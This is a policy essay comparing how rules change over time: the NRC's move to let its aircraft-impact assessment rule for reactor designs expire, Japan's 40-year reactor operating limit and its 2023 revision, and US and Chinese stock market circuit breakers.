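The NRC classed the objections to the aircraft item in six of the 15 submissions as significant. These six came from state agencies in Nevada and New York, the Institute for Policy Integrity, which the NRC described as an academic organisation, and three private citizens. One citizen, Stewart Schneider, shares a name with the official the NRC listed as its contact for the 2009 rule. *Advocacy Comments on NRC's Sunset Rule*, from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses in federal rulemaking, supported expiry dates for outdated and duplicative regulations in general.

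On 8 January the NRC withdrew the aircraft item and let the rest of the package take effect (NRC, *The Sunset Rule*, 2026). The regulations it still covers expire on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends them. The package also sets the conditions under which future NRC regulations must expire within five years (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*, 2026).

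Three months later the NRC answered the objections and restored the aircraft item in a final rule, also called *The Sunset Rule* (2026). Under the new text, the requirement "shall cease to have effect on April 8, 2027, unless the NRC determines" that it should continue. Before extending it, the NRC must invite and consider public comments on its costs and benefits. Each extension can last no more than five years, but the NRC says it can grant as many as it thinks appropriate.

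In a May press release, the NRC called the requirement "duplicative and outdated". On 26 June it asked for comments on the costs and benefits of the regulations it had identified for removal, which appear to include the aircraft rule. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule*, applicants must still comply until at least April 2027.

### Do other rules do the same job?

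The NRC argues for ending the rule largely because other requirements also deal with aircraft or their effects. The critics answered that these requirements do different things from the rule.

| Requirement | What it covers | How it differs from the aircraft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Section 50.155, on extreme events | Plans for keeping fuel cool after fires or explosions destroy a large area | Deals mainly with the response to damage, not the original design |
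| Part 100, on reactor sites | Aircraft hazards at a particular site | Asks whether the plant's standard design accidents should include a crash there |
| Part 53, a new licensing system | A broad assessment of the risks to a design | Applies only to companies that choose this system, and contains no specific aircraft test |

The critics have the better argument on section 50.155. One part of it deals with fires and explosions of the kind an aircraft could cause, so some critics were wrong to say that it covered only natural disasters. But that part carries forward requirements from the 2002 order, which were already in the NRC's regulations when it adopted the aircraft rule. In 2009 the agency called the two sets of requirements "complementary" and explained why it wanted both. In 2026 it conceded that they have "slightly different objectives".

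Part 53 is a better substitute, in principle, because it requires applicants to examine a wide range of possible failures and hazards. Critics objected in December that Part 53 was not yet final. The NRC completed it in March 2026 and removed the aircraft requirement from the final text. A company that chooses Part 53 can therefore avoid that requirement whatever the NRC decides about section 50.150.

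The NRC also argues that better airport security and stronger cockpit doors have made an attack less likely. In Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026), Jeremy Groom, the acting head of its reactor office, says the extreme scenarios "really aren't the same as what they were 20-plus years ago". But the rule dates from 2009, and American airliners had to have reinforced cockpit doors by 2003, so the doors don't make an attack less likely than when the rule was written. The NRC also said in 2009 that it would not link the crash scenario to assessments of the current threat. It wanted new plants to be more robust in general, and better airport security does not remove that reason for the rule.

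The NRC's argument about cost is stronger. Groom said that with many companies designing many reactors, "the enhancement doesn't outweigh the cost anymore". If ten companies each pay for an assessment and design changes but only two ever build a reactor, much of the money will have bought little protection. But the NRC gave no estimate of the new costs. It prepared no regulatory analysis for the April rule because it considered adding an expiry date an administrative step. When critics said it could not end the requirement without a formal cost-benefit analysis, the NRC agreed and promised to do one first.

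### Designers who have already complied

None of the six significant objections came from a reactor company. Designers who have already complied will not get back the money they spent on their assessments when the rule expires, and they may have to compete with newer designs that never had to meet the test. But they can tell customers that their reactors have protection that a competitor's may lack, and expiry would give them more freedom to change their designs.

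Currently, a company that alters an aircraft-protection feature must consider how the change affects its original assessment and describe how the plant still meets the test. If the rule expires, the general procedure for plant changes, section 50.59, will apply instead. A critic warned that companies could then remove the protection. The NRC agreed that certain companies could change these features, but said they would first have to evaluate the effect on safety.

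This safeguard may be weaker than it sounds. Section 50.59 mainly asks whether a change would make the accidents in a plant's safety report more likely or more serious, or create a new kind of accident. A wall built only to stop an airliner may matter little to those questions. Power Magazine reports that the NRC's July 2026 proposal would also let companies use risk estimates to make more changes without prior approval. Few owners are likely to demolish a finished wall, so this freedom matters more to a company that has an approved design but has not started building.

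### When a rule expires unless someone acts

The NRC could have repealed the aircraft rule in the ordinary way, but it would have needed reasons that could survive a court challenge. The US Supreme Court held in 1983 that judges should review an agency's decision to rescind a safety rule by the same standard as a decision to adopt one. With an expiry date, the rule lapses unless its supporters persuade the NRC to extend it in time.

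The April rule's wording makes this problem worse. It requires the NRC to consider comments before extending the requirement, but sets no conditions for letting it expire. The promise of a full analysis appears only in the explanation accompanying the rule. If the NRC ran out of time or staff, the requirement would still end on 8 April.

The case for forcing a review is reasonable. The 2009 cost estimate was based on a market that has changed, and without a deadline the NRC might have left it alone for many more years. In response to objections, the agency has already explained itself in much more detail than it did in December. An expiry date can also lead to renewal if the evidence supports the rule.

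The evidence may never be clear, because nobody can reliably estimate how often terrorists will crash an airliner into a reactor, or how many of those crashes a better design would make harmless. In 2009 the NRC decided that the rule's benefits justified its cost, though it could not measure those benefits. It now expects that they do not, again without measuring them. When the evidence cannot settle a question, the result depends largely on which side has to prove its case, and the expiry date moved that burden to the people who want to keep the rule.

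An extension would also create some uncertainty. Designing and licensing a reactor can take longer than five years, so a company could start work under the requirement and finish after it had expired. Some companies might wait to see what happens, or choose Part 53.

A lapse would also be hard to reverse. The NRC could adopt the requirement again for later applicants, but reactors approved in the meantime could operate for decades without the protection. To impose the requirement on those reactors, the agency would normally have to meet the cost-benefit test in the backfit rule. It would have to prove a benefit it has never quantified, and the changes would cost far more than they would have during design.

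## Japan's 40-year limit on reactors after Fukushima (2012)

In June 2012, after the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament limited each reactor to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. The same law made existing reactors meet new safety standards, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had exempted existing reactors from its aircraft rule. Nobody had calculated that a reactor becomes unsafe after 40 or 60 years. In 2023 parliament kept both limits but let operators exclude some years of shutdown from the count.

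### The accident and the Kurokawa commission

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment that operators needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. More than two years later, about 150,000 people were still living away from their homes, according to Japan's present regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The country's other reactors shut down one by one for routine inspections, and by May 2012 none was running.

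Parliament appointed ten experts from outside government to investigate, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. The Kurokawa commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company. The regulator at the time belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Its officials knew less about the plants than the companies did, and the companies pressed them to delay or weaken new rules. The commission found that Tokyo Electric and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut all power at the plant, but the regulator never ordered the company to prepare for one.

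The commission investigating the accident published its report on 5 July 2012, according to *第３０回原子力委員会定例会議議事録* (2012), the minutes of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body. Parliament had passed the new law 15 days earlier, on 20 June. The timing did little harm to the reform of the regulator, since the government had already proposed separating it from METI and legislators could follow the investigating commission's public hearings. But legislators set the age limit without waiting for the commission's findings on what had caused the accident.

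### What the law changed

The government's first bill, approved by the cabinet in January 2012, would have put a new regulator under the Environment Ministry. Goshi Hosono, the minister responsible for the nuclear crisis, set out its other aims in *原子力組織制度改革法案等の閣議決定に当たって* (2012). He wanted companies to prepare for severe accidents and bring plants that already had permits up to the latest standards. Plants that could not meet them would have to close. The government later withdrew the bill, but the June law kept these measures and created the NRA, a more independent body with five commissioners.

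The new standards addressed what had gone wrong more directly than any other part of the law. The American backfit rule limits new requirements on existing plants, whereas in Japan each owner had to satisfy the NRA before restarting a reactor. The NRA enforced this requirement in November 2024, when it refused to approve the Tsuruga 2 reactor, according to *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2025), a list from the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body.

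The 40-year limit ran from the date a reactor passed its first inspection before operation. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) could then approve one extension, whose length the cabinet would set, up to 20 years. Because this maximum was in a statute, neither the NRA nor the cabinet could raise it without parliament. The NRA's *高経年化した発電用原子炉に関する安全規制の検討* (2022), a paper on regulating old reactors, reproduces the provision.

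### Why 40?

Before 2012, Japan had no legal limit on a reactor's age. To keep a reactor running, companies had to carry out safety checks at 30 years and again at 40, according to Power Magazine. Eco-Business' *Limitation of nuclear reactor operation to 40 years as general rule* reports that Hosono did not say why he had chosen 40 when he announced the limit on 6 January 2012. Officials setting up the new regulator said 40 years was the guideline for assessing the embrittlement of reactor pressure vessels.

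A reactor's pressure vessel is the thick steel container that holds the core. Neutrons from the fuel slowly make the steel more brittle and more likely to crack if cold water enters suddenly in an emergency. To measure this, engineers put capsules of sample steel inside the vessel, where they receive more neutrons than the wall does. The NRA explains that the samples therefore age faster than the wall and give an early indication of its future condition.

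The government gave a fuller explanation in February 2012, after Sanae Takaichi, then an opposition legislator, asked for the technical basis. According to the reply, quoted in the NRA's *＜原子力規制庁への質問＞について* (2023), companies applying for permits had often assumed 40 years of use when assessing embrittlement and similar effects, so the government had chosen 40 years "in principle". That is a reason to look closely at a reactor after 40 years, but it doesn't show that the reactor will be unsafe in its 41st, because designers assume a period of use to show that equipment will last at least that long.

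The prefectures that hosted reactors also wanted an explanation of the limit. The central government had until then told them to expect operating lives of some 50 years or more, according to Fukui Prefecture's *国が原子炉等規制法の見直し案を発表したことについて* (2012). The governor of Shimane said the choice of 40 years needed explaining and noted that investigators had not yet established whether ageing had contributed to the accident (Shimane Prefecture's *原子炉等規制法等の改正にかかる細野原発事故担当相の会見に対する知事コメント*, 2012).

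A 40-year limit would not have closed any of the three Fukushima reactors that melted down before the tsunami struck them. The oldest began commercial operation on 26 March 1971, so the tsunami arrived 15 days before its fortieth anniversary. The other two were younger.

Many engineers preferred to judge each reactor by its condition. *原子炉規制法に一本化の改善点(運転期間延長）*, a paper on the Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers' website, argues that extensions of 20 or even 40 years are reasonable after a detailed assessment. It notes that American regulators had already approved 20 more years for 71 of 104 reactors. JAIF's *各国の原子力発電所の運転期間(初期運転期間と延長運転期間)の制度的枠組* (2026) reports that France and the Czech Republic set no fixed limit as long as a reactor meets safety requirements, while Hungary initially licenses reactors for 30 years.

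Nobuhiko Ban, an NRA commissioner, later fairly described the 40- and 60-year figures as policy judgements in the end, though not entirely without a technical basis. The 40-year figure did not come from a calculation that researchers could check and correct, as they could with the 5 percent figure in the American hydrogen rule, which was far too low.

### Eight applications and eight extensions

Hosono said in January 2012 that the government would allow extensions only in "very exceptional" cases and would decide them on scientific, not political, grounds. Critics were already calling the 20-year extension a loophole, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

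Operators have since applied to extend the operation of eight reactors, and the NRA has approved all eight applications. JAERO, a Japanese organisation that provides information about nuclear power, gives the dates of the first six approvals.

| Reactor | Started | Extension approved | Age in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahama 1 | November 1974 | June 2016 | 52 |
| Takahama 2 | November 1975 | June 2016 | 51 |
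| Mihama 3 | December 1976 | November 2016 | 50 |
| Tokai 2 | November 1978 | November 2018 | 48 |
| Sendai 1 | July 1984 | November 2023 | 42 |
| Takahama 3 | January 1985 | May 2024 | 41 |
| Takahama 4 | June 1985 | May 2024 | 41 |
| Sendai 2 | November 1985 | November 2023 | 41 |

The law did not require extensions to be rare. The NRA could approve one only if the reactor would still meet technical standards after allowing for further deterioration, but the law set no maximum number of extensions and did not make approval depend on whether the country needed the electricity. In his statement, Hosono was predicting how officials would use this power, and his party lost office in December 2012.

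The limit may still have had some effect. Japan had 54 reactors in early 2012 and has 33 now. Ten of the 21 that closed were at the two Fukushima plants, and owners chose to retire the other 11. Many of these were old and fairly small, and their owners would have had to pay for major safety work on reactors that could run for only another 20 years or so. The cost of meeting the new standards was probably at least as important as the age limit, though their effects are hard to separate.

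A reactor had to get its extension before it turned 40 or close for good, even if the only reason for the delay was that the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had not finished its review. Tomoyuki Sugiyama, who later joined the NRA, thought this had put reviewers under pressure to approve reactors in time. Sugiyama also pointed out that the 40 years started with a reactor's first inspection, so a company could build an outdated design today and still expect to run it for 40 years.

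### A different law and a different ministry

Electricity companies asked the NRA not to count some shutdown periods toward the 40- and 60-year limits. They argued that the deterioration of important safety equipment during a shutdown was not a technical problem, according to the NRA's *高経年化した発電用原子炉に関する安全規制の概要（案）* (2023). The NRA answered in July 2020 that it could not identify any period in which a reactor did not deteriorate. But it added that how long the country should use its reactors was a question of energy policy, on which the NRA should not give an opinion.

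In 2022, a METI official told the NRA that rules on how long reactors may run belonged in laws on energy use, and that METI was considering whether to let them run longer. Parliament passed the change in May 2023, and it took effect on 6 June 2025.

| | Under the 2012 law | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves operation beyond 40 years | NRA, under the law on reactor safety | METI's minister, under the Electricity Business Act |
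| Maximum | 60 calendar years | 60 years, not counting certain shutdowns |
| Grounds for an extension | The reactor will meet technical standards as it ages | Includes stable electricity supply and use of non-fossil energy |
| NRA's checks on ageing | At 30 years and every ten years after that, plus a review for the extension at 40 | Approval of a management plan at 30 years and at least every ten years after that |

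A reactor therefore needs approval from both bodies, and the NRA can still stop one that fails its checks. The 2023 law also gave the NRA's ageing checks a firmer legal basis by putting them in a statute, though the NRA's regulations already required most of them. A company that operates without an approved plan can lose its permit.

METI's *Promulgation of Ministerial Ordinance Partially Revising the Regulations for Enforcement* (2025) describes the excluded time as periods when operators shut down reactors because of "factors beyond their control". These include time spent adapting to new safety rules, following official advice to stop, or obeying a court order that later proves unnecessary. In 2016, for example, a district court stopped Takahama 3, and a higher court reversed the order a year later. *GX 脱炭素電源法案に関する質問* (2023), a list of questions from the environmental group FoE Japan,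 asks whether officials should decide that a court-ordered shutdown was unnecessary. It also objects to a final category of unforeseeable causes, which METI can define by ordinance.

### How 60 years can become 72

Takahama 2, on the coast of Fukui Prefecture, started on 14 November 1975. Under the 2012 law it would have had to close by November 2035, 60 years later.

Takahama 2 shut down for an inspection in November 2011. It restarted in September 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan operable reactors, share of generation, under construction, CO2 mitigation*. If METI excludes the whole shutdown, nearly 12 years, from the reactor's operating time, Takahama 2 can run until 2047, about 72 years after it started. AFP's *Japan allows longer nuclear plant lifespans* (2025) gives the same year for a reactor in Fukui that had been idle for 12 years. The date would be earlier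 if METI counted part of the shutdown, such as the initial routine inspection, as operating time.

Whether a reactor's age limit should exclude time spent shut down depends on which part of the reactor is ageing. Embrittlement, the main reason officials gave for the limit in 2012, is caused by neutrons and largely stops when the reactor does. If it were the only concern, counting years of operation would make more sense than counting calendar years. But some equipment deteriorates even when the reactor is idle, and spare parts become harder to find. In 2047 the oldest concrete at Takahama 2 would be more than 72 years old, however long the reactor had been shut down.

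### The dissent within the regulator

The NRA's five commissioners voted on the matching changes to their own law on 13 February 2023. The minutes, *令和４年度原子力規制委員会 第72回臨時会議議事録* (2023), show that four voted in favour and one, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against.

Ishiwatari gave three reasons for voting against the changes:

- No new scientific or technical finding lay behind them.
- They did not make reactors safer.
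- The more strictly the NRA reviewed a reactor, the longer the review would take and the older the reactor could be when it finally closed.

Ishiwatari also questioned the 2020 statement that the length of operation was not a matter for the NRA. The statement had followed six technical meetings with the industry, but he searched the minutes of all six and found no discussion of that point. None of the commissioners present had written it. He thought it had originally meant only that science could not determine a single number of years for the limit, and that this was no reason to remove the limit from the safety law.

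The chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, replied that reactors age differently, so the NRA should test each one instead of setting a common lifetime. He said there were already data on how vessel steel, concrete and cables would behave beyond 60 years. He also argued that METI was going to let some reactors run past 60, and the existing safety law had no procedure for checking them at that age. If the NRA refused to change the law, it might be unable to regulate them properly.

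The commissioners disagreed most sharply about time spent on reviews. Yamanaka accepted that the new count could put pressure on reviewers but said they should stay strict. If a company deliberately caused delay, the NRA could suspend the review. Ishiwatari answered that the time suspended would also be added to the reactor's life. Sugiyama thought companies had nothing to gain from delay, because a reactor that aged while idle would be less likely to pass its next check. METI's later wording about factors beyond an operator's control should exclude delays that a company causes, but long reviews that are nobody's fault remain a problem.

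Two of the four who voted in favour had doubts. Ban was uneasy that the NRA had settled the procedure before deciding what it would require of reactors older than 60. Sugiyama complained that the commissioners had rushed to meet a deadline set by others, although they were supposed to be independent, and that they had explained far too little to the public. He wanted future standards to demand some features of modern reactors that owners could not easily add to old ones, even if this forced several to close. Ban asked whether that meant specifying equipment instead of results, and Sugiyama said it partly did. Such a design standard might deal with old designs better than any age limit.

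Ishiwatari was right that the change was not based on new science. For reactors up to 60 years old, the new safety checks are at least as strict as the old ones, and the NRA must now approve a new plan every ten years instead of approving 20 years at once. For reactors older than 60, the change replaces a firm limit with tests that the NRA had not yet designed when it voted.

### A safety rule or an energy rule?

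METI said the 2023 law would "ensure a stable supply of electricity" and promote carbon-free power (Taipei Times, 2023). Japan still relied heavily on imported fossil fuels, energy prices had risen sharply, and the government had promised carbon neutrality by 2050. The age limit mattered to these plans. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *長期運転に関する論点* shows that even if all 36 existing and unfinished reactors ran for 60 years, only 23 would be left in 2050. They would produce about 166 billion kilowatt-hours a year, less than the 187 to 206 billion that the government wanted from nuclear power in 2030.

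Critics said that the government had turned a safety rule into a rule about energy supply. Their best evidence was Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's answers in parliament two days after the NRA's vote. Sakagami (2023) quotes them in *規制委で何が議論されたのか*, a presentation by a citizens' group that monitors the regulator. Kishida said that legislators had set the 60-year limit for safety reasons, and that the revision was a response to tight energy supplies and did not rest on new scientific or technical knowledge. He added that every reactor would still have to meet the NRA's standards.

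According to JAIF, an industry group, moving the limit to the Electricity Business Act made clear that it was a matter of energy policy and corrected misconceptions about the safety of older reactors. In November 2022, METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (2022) had declined to say whether the limit was a safety regulation, because the law in question was the NRA's responsibility.

The critics are right that the limit was originally a safety rule. The government told Takaichi in 2012 that it was limiting the length of operation to reduce safety risks, and parliament put the limit in the law on reactor safety. The number 40 was partly a policy choice, but speed limits are also safety rules even though no calculation shows that 50 kilometres an hour is safe and 51 is not.

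But the limit was easier to change because it was not based on a calculation. The 2012 government had not said how much it expected the limit to reduce risk, so METI did not have to show that the risk had fallen. METI could accept that safety came first, leave safety to the NRA and treat the number of years as a separate question. The government could also say that it had kept the 60-year framework, although some reactors may now run for more than 70 calendar years.

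### The position in 2026

Fifteen of Japan's 33 reactors have restarted since the accident, according to JAIF. It counts six of these as more than 40 years old, but the start dates in the NRA's list give seven. Mihama 3 became the third to reach 50 years on 1 December. Two weeks earlier, an International Atomic Energy Agency team had completed a follow-up review of its long-term operation (World Nuclear News' *IAEA sees commitment to safety at Kansai's Mihama unit 3*, 2026). The NRA had already approved ageing plans for twelve reactors when the new system took effect in June 2025 (The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan's Nuclear Policy Marks Dramatic Shift With New Law*, 2025).

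Japan's energy plan of February 2025 also dropped an earlier promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as much as possible (Hirano, Fujimoto and colleagues, *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2025*, 2025). In June 2026 METI proposed replacing two to five old reactors by the 2040s and a total of 11 to 14 by the 2050s, which The Straits Times' *Japan seeks to replace up to 5 nuclear reactors by 2040s* (2026) describes as the first such target since the accident. Longer operation only postpones the decline in nuclear capacity, so the government also needs new reactors.

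Another post-Fukushima rule requires each plant to have a separate facility from which staff can keep control of a reactor after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate aircraft crash. In 2020 the Sendai 1 reactor had to shut down because its facility was late. In August 2026 the NRA extended the deadlines for these facilities, which prevented at least one further shutdown, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*.

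No reactor will need the years excluded from its operating limit until November 2034, when Takahama 1 turns 60. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has until then to decide what an operator must show to keep running a reactor of that age.

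## Stock market circuit breakers after the 1987 crash

American stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the worst one-day fall in their history. These rules halt trading when prices fall sharply. In 1997, traders learned within an hour that the exchanges had set the triggers too low. Nobody could find out as quickly whether Japan's 40-year limit on reactors was too short.

### The crash and the Brady task force

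On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. In four trading days US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value, although only 3 percent of them changed hands. President Reagan gave a panel of five, led by the investment banker and former senator Nicholas Brady, 60 days to investigate.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) thought that ordinary bad news had started the fall. The trade deficit was unexpectedly large, which pushed up interest rates, and a tax proposal hurt the shares of takeover targets. The task force then explained how program trading, in which computers help to trade whole baskets of shares at once, had made things much worse:

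1. Some large investors used a strategy called portfolio insurance. To limit their losses, they sold more as prices fell, often in the form of stock index futures, which are contracts that follow the value of an index.
2. Other traders expected this selling and sold first.
3. When futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, traders called index arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares. This spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

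A few firms did much of the selling. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion.

Poor links between the markets added to the trouble. After midday, arbitrageurs could no longer rely on the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system, and share and futures prices diverged. Traders also feared that a clearinghouse, which guarantees that both sides of a trade will pay, might fail. The task force concluded that shares, options and futures were "in fact one market", although different agencies regulated them.

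Others put less blame on program trading. Ruder (1988), chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock exchanges, reported that his staff had found no single factor responsible. Share prices also crashed in countries where portfolio insurance was rare. The case for a trading halt did not depend on knowing what caused the crash, because a halt stops panic selling whatever started it.

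### What became of the five recommendations

| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| One agency, probably the Federal Reserve, to coordinate rules that affect several markets | Reagan instead formed the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of four existing agencies |
| A unified clearing system | Shares and futures kept separate clearinghouses, though some later let traders offset positions |
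| Consistent margins, the deposits traders must put down | Congress gave the Federal Reserve power over margins on index futures in 1992, and the Federal Reserve delegated it to the futures regulator |
| Coordinated circuit breakers | Exchanges adopted them in October 1988 |
| Systems to monitor trading across markets | Ten years later, SEC staff still had to reconstruct a market fall from a sample of 40 shares and interviews with traders |

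The Los Angeles Times' *If It's Broke, Fix It* reports that Brady called the proposals "relatively minor changes", but traders quoted in the paper's *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988) thought them too radical. Circuit breakers were probably easier to adopt than the other proposals because no agency had to give up power.

In May 1988 the President's Working Group proposed the first triggers. The Los Angeles Times' *'Circuit Breaker' Proposed to Limit Markets' Volatility* reports that Brady thought the group had done about 80 percent of what was needed but had left out margins. Robert Kirby, a member of Brady's task force, thought the first trigger was much too high. "At 250 points, they must be out the window ledge by then," he said. He wanted a 15-minute halt after a fall of 100 points, about 5 percent at the time, so that halts would become routine.

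### The 1988 rule

A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading in all shares, and in the options and futures tied to them, when an index falls by a set amount from the previous day's close. The 1988 version stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

The exchanges wrote the circuit breaker rule, and the SEC approved it on 19 October 1988, the first anniversary of the crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) approved matching rules for futures. Congress had not put the triggers in a statute, so the exchanges and the two regulators could change them.

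The people who wrote the circuit breaker rules had good evidence that markets could stop in a disorderly way. On 20 October 1987, the day after the crash, exchanges suspended trading in many shares, options and futures at different times. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report, quotes the Brady task force's argument that planned halts were better than the "unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". But nobody knew whether a planned halt would calm traders, because American markets had never tried a coordinated one.

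### How 250 points lost its meaning

A fall of 250 points is a large loss when the index is low and a small one when it is high. To find the percentage, divide the points by the previous day's close:

- In October 1988 the Dow was at about 2,100, so 250 points was 250 ÷ 2,100, or 12 percent.
- By July 1996 the Dow had risen to about 5,550, and 250 points was only 4.5 percent.
- On 27 October 1997 the exchanges halted trading after a fall of 350 points, their new first trigger. The Dow had closed at 7,715.41 the previous Friday, so this was 350 ÷ 7,715.41, or 4.54 percent.

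To keep the trigger at the original 12 percent, the exchanges would have had to set it at about 926 points in 1997. Although they had raised the number of points, the rule had become more than twice as sensitive. Any fixed limit on a quantity that grows, such as a compute threshold for AI models, can become stricter in the same way.

The President's Working Group had foreseen the problem in 1988 and expected quarterly reviews to keep the triggers near 12 and 20 percent. The rule was also a pilot that the exchanges and regulators had to renew every year. Yet the 250-point trigger lasted more than eight years, because it never stopped trading in that time, so nobody suffered from its being too low, and because every exchange had to agree on a replacement.

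By 1995 the SEC and the CFTC had become concerned about the circuit breakers. In July 1996 they approved shorter halts, because better computers let firms handle large numbers of orders faster, and urged the exchanges to consider higher triggers. In October the two agencies extended the pilot for six months, and the SEC again urged the exchanges to consider raising the triggers. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* put the first trigger at only 4.1 percent of the Dow by then. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997.

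### The first halt

On 27 October 1997 worries about Asian economies pushed American shares down. CNNfn's *Dow's drop sparks curbs* (1997) describes the first use of the circuit breaker, which halted trading at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, and the Dow reached the 550-point trigger at 3:30. That trigger required an hour's halt, but only half an hour of the session was left, so the market closed for the day. The Dow had lost more points than in the 1987 crash but only 7.2 percent of its value, and it regained more than half the loss the next day.

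SEC staff interviewed the firms that had traded most. All of them thought the first trigger was too low, and the traders saw little purpose in the early close. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, without any need to shut the market. One firm lost over $1 million because it could not close an options position in time. The staff warned that such losses could have been far larger on a day when many options expired.

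Less than six months later, the exchanges replaced the point triggers with percentages. They recalculated the triggers every quarter from the Dow's recent average, so the rule no longer became stricter as the market grew. They also shortened or cancelled most late-day halts so the market could close normally.

| Approved | Triggers | Length of halt | What prompted the change, and how long it took |
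|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 Dow points (12% and 19%) | 1 hour, 2 hours | The 1987 crash, 12 months |
| July 1996 | The same points (by then 4.5% and 7%) | 30 minutes, 1 hour | Regulators' concern, a year or more |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 Dow points (5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes, 1 hour | Regulators' request in July 1996, six months |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow | Up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, rest of day | The 1997 halt, under six months |
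| May 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of day | The 2010 flash crash, 25 months |

The last change came after the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent and recovered within minutes without reaching the 10 percent trigger. The exchanges lowered the triggers and began to recalculate them daily. They also switched from the Dow to the S&P 500, which corresponds more closely to the main futures contract.

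None of these percentages came from a formula. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and their advisers from trading firms, says the industry had in effect "split the difference" in 2012 between triggers that had proved too low and others that had proved too high. The working group thought more precision was impossible.

### Four halts in March 2020

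The 2012 triggers had their first real test in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days that month, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | -8.0% | -7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | -9.6% | -9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | -12.2% | -12.0% |
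| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | -9.8% | -5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. The MWCB Working Group found that exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, and that every S&P 500 stock resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But staff at the main futures exchange halted trading by hand after a telephone call, about a minute late, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

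It is harder to show that the halts calmed anyone. Prices swung less after trading resumed, which the group took as a sign of success. But prices might have settled anyway, and the group had no similar day without a halt for comparison. Its members also ran the system they were assessing. Still, the evidence gives little reason to think the halts did harm.

That October, the futures exchange widened its overnight price limit from 5 to 7 percent to match the first trigger for shares. It also began to reopen futures five minutes before shares, so that stock traders would have a price to guide them. The exchanges did not change the triggers for shares. In March 2022 the SEC made the 2012 rules permanent in its order *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), including the 20 percent trigger, which has never halted trading. The order ended almost ten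 years of pilot status, so the exchanges no longer have to renew the rules.

### Does a nearby trigger make people sell faster?

Critics worry that a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is supposed to interrupt. If traders expect a halt, they may hurry to sell before it starts and push prices down to the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The evidence from 1997 is mixed on whether traders rush to sell before a halt. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the first trigger and then recovered about 70 points, and trading volume did not surge just before the first halt. There are stronger signs of a rush before the second. After trading resumed, S&P 500 shares fell by 0.10 percent a minute, ten times as fast as that morning, and firms told the SEC staff that the second halt had seemed almost inevitable. Traders also had more reason to hurry, because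 the second halt would stop trading until the next day, while the first had lasted half an hour. But the fastest falls did not come right before the second trigger, and the staff would not draw a firm conclusion from one afternoon.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 percent in 2020, partly because prices kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to the triggers. This is weak evidence, since a magnet effect would speed up selling before a halt, not after it. On 16 March there was only one second in which selling could have sped up. A study by WFE, a trade body for stock exchanges, tested for the effect more directly with detailed trading data and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

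### China's four days

The best-known evidence for a magnet effect comes from China, where share prices fell by more than 40 percent between mid-June and late August 2015. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges then adopted a circuit breaker with the approval of the national securities regulator. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, rose or fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it rose or fell 7 percent.

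China's circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 percent in the early afternoon, which halted trading. About six minutes after trading resumed, the decline reached 7 percent. On 7 January the index hit both triggers within half an hour of opening, and investors could trade for only about 15 minutes that day. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days. The regulator said that it had not worked as hoped and had done more harm than good because of a magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell as a halt approaches.

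Worries about China's economy and currency also pushed prices down that week. Shares rose on 8 January, the first day without the breaker, but fell about 5 percent on the next trading day. So the breaker cannot explain the whole decline, though it probably made the two worst days more frantic.

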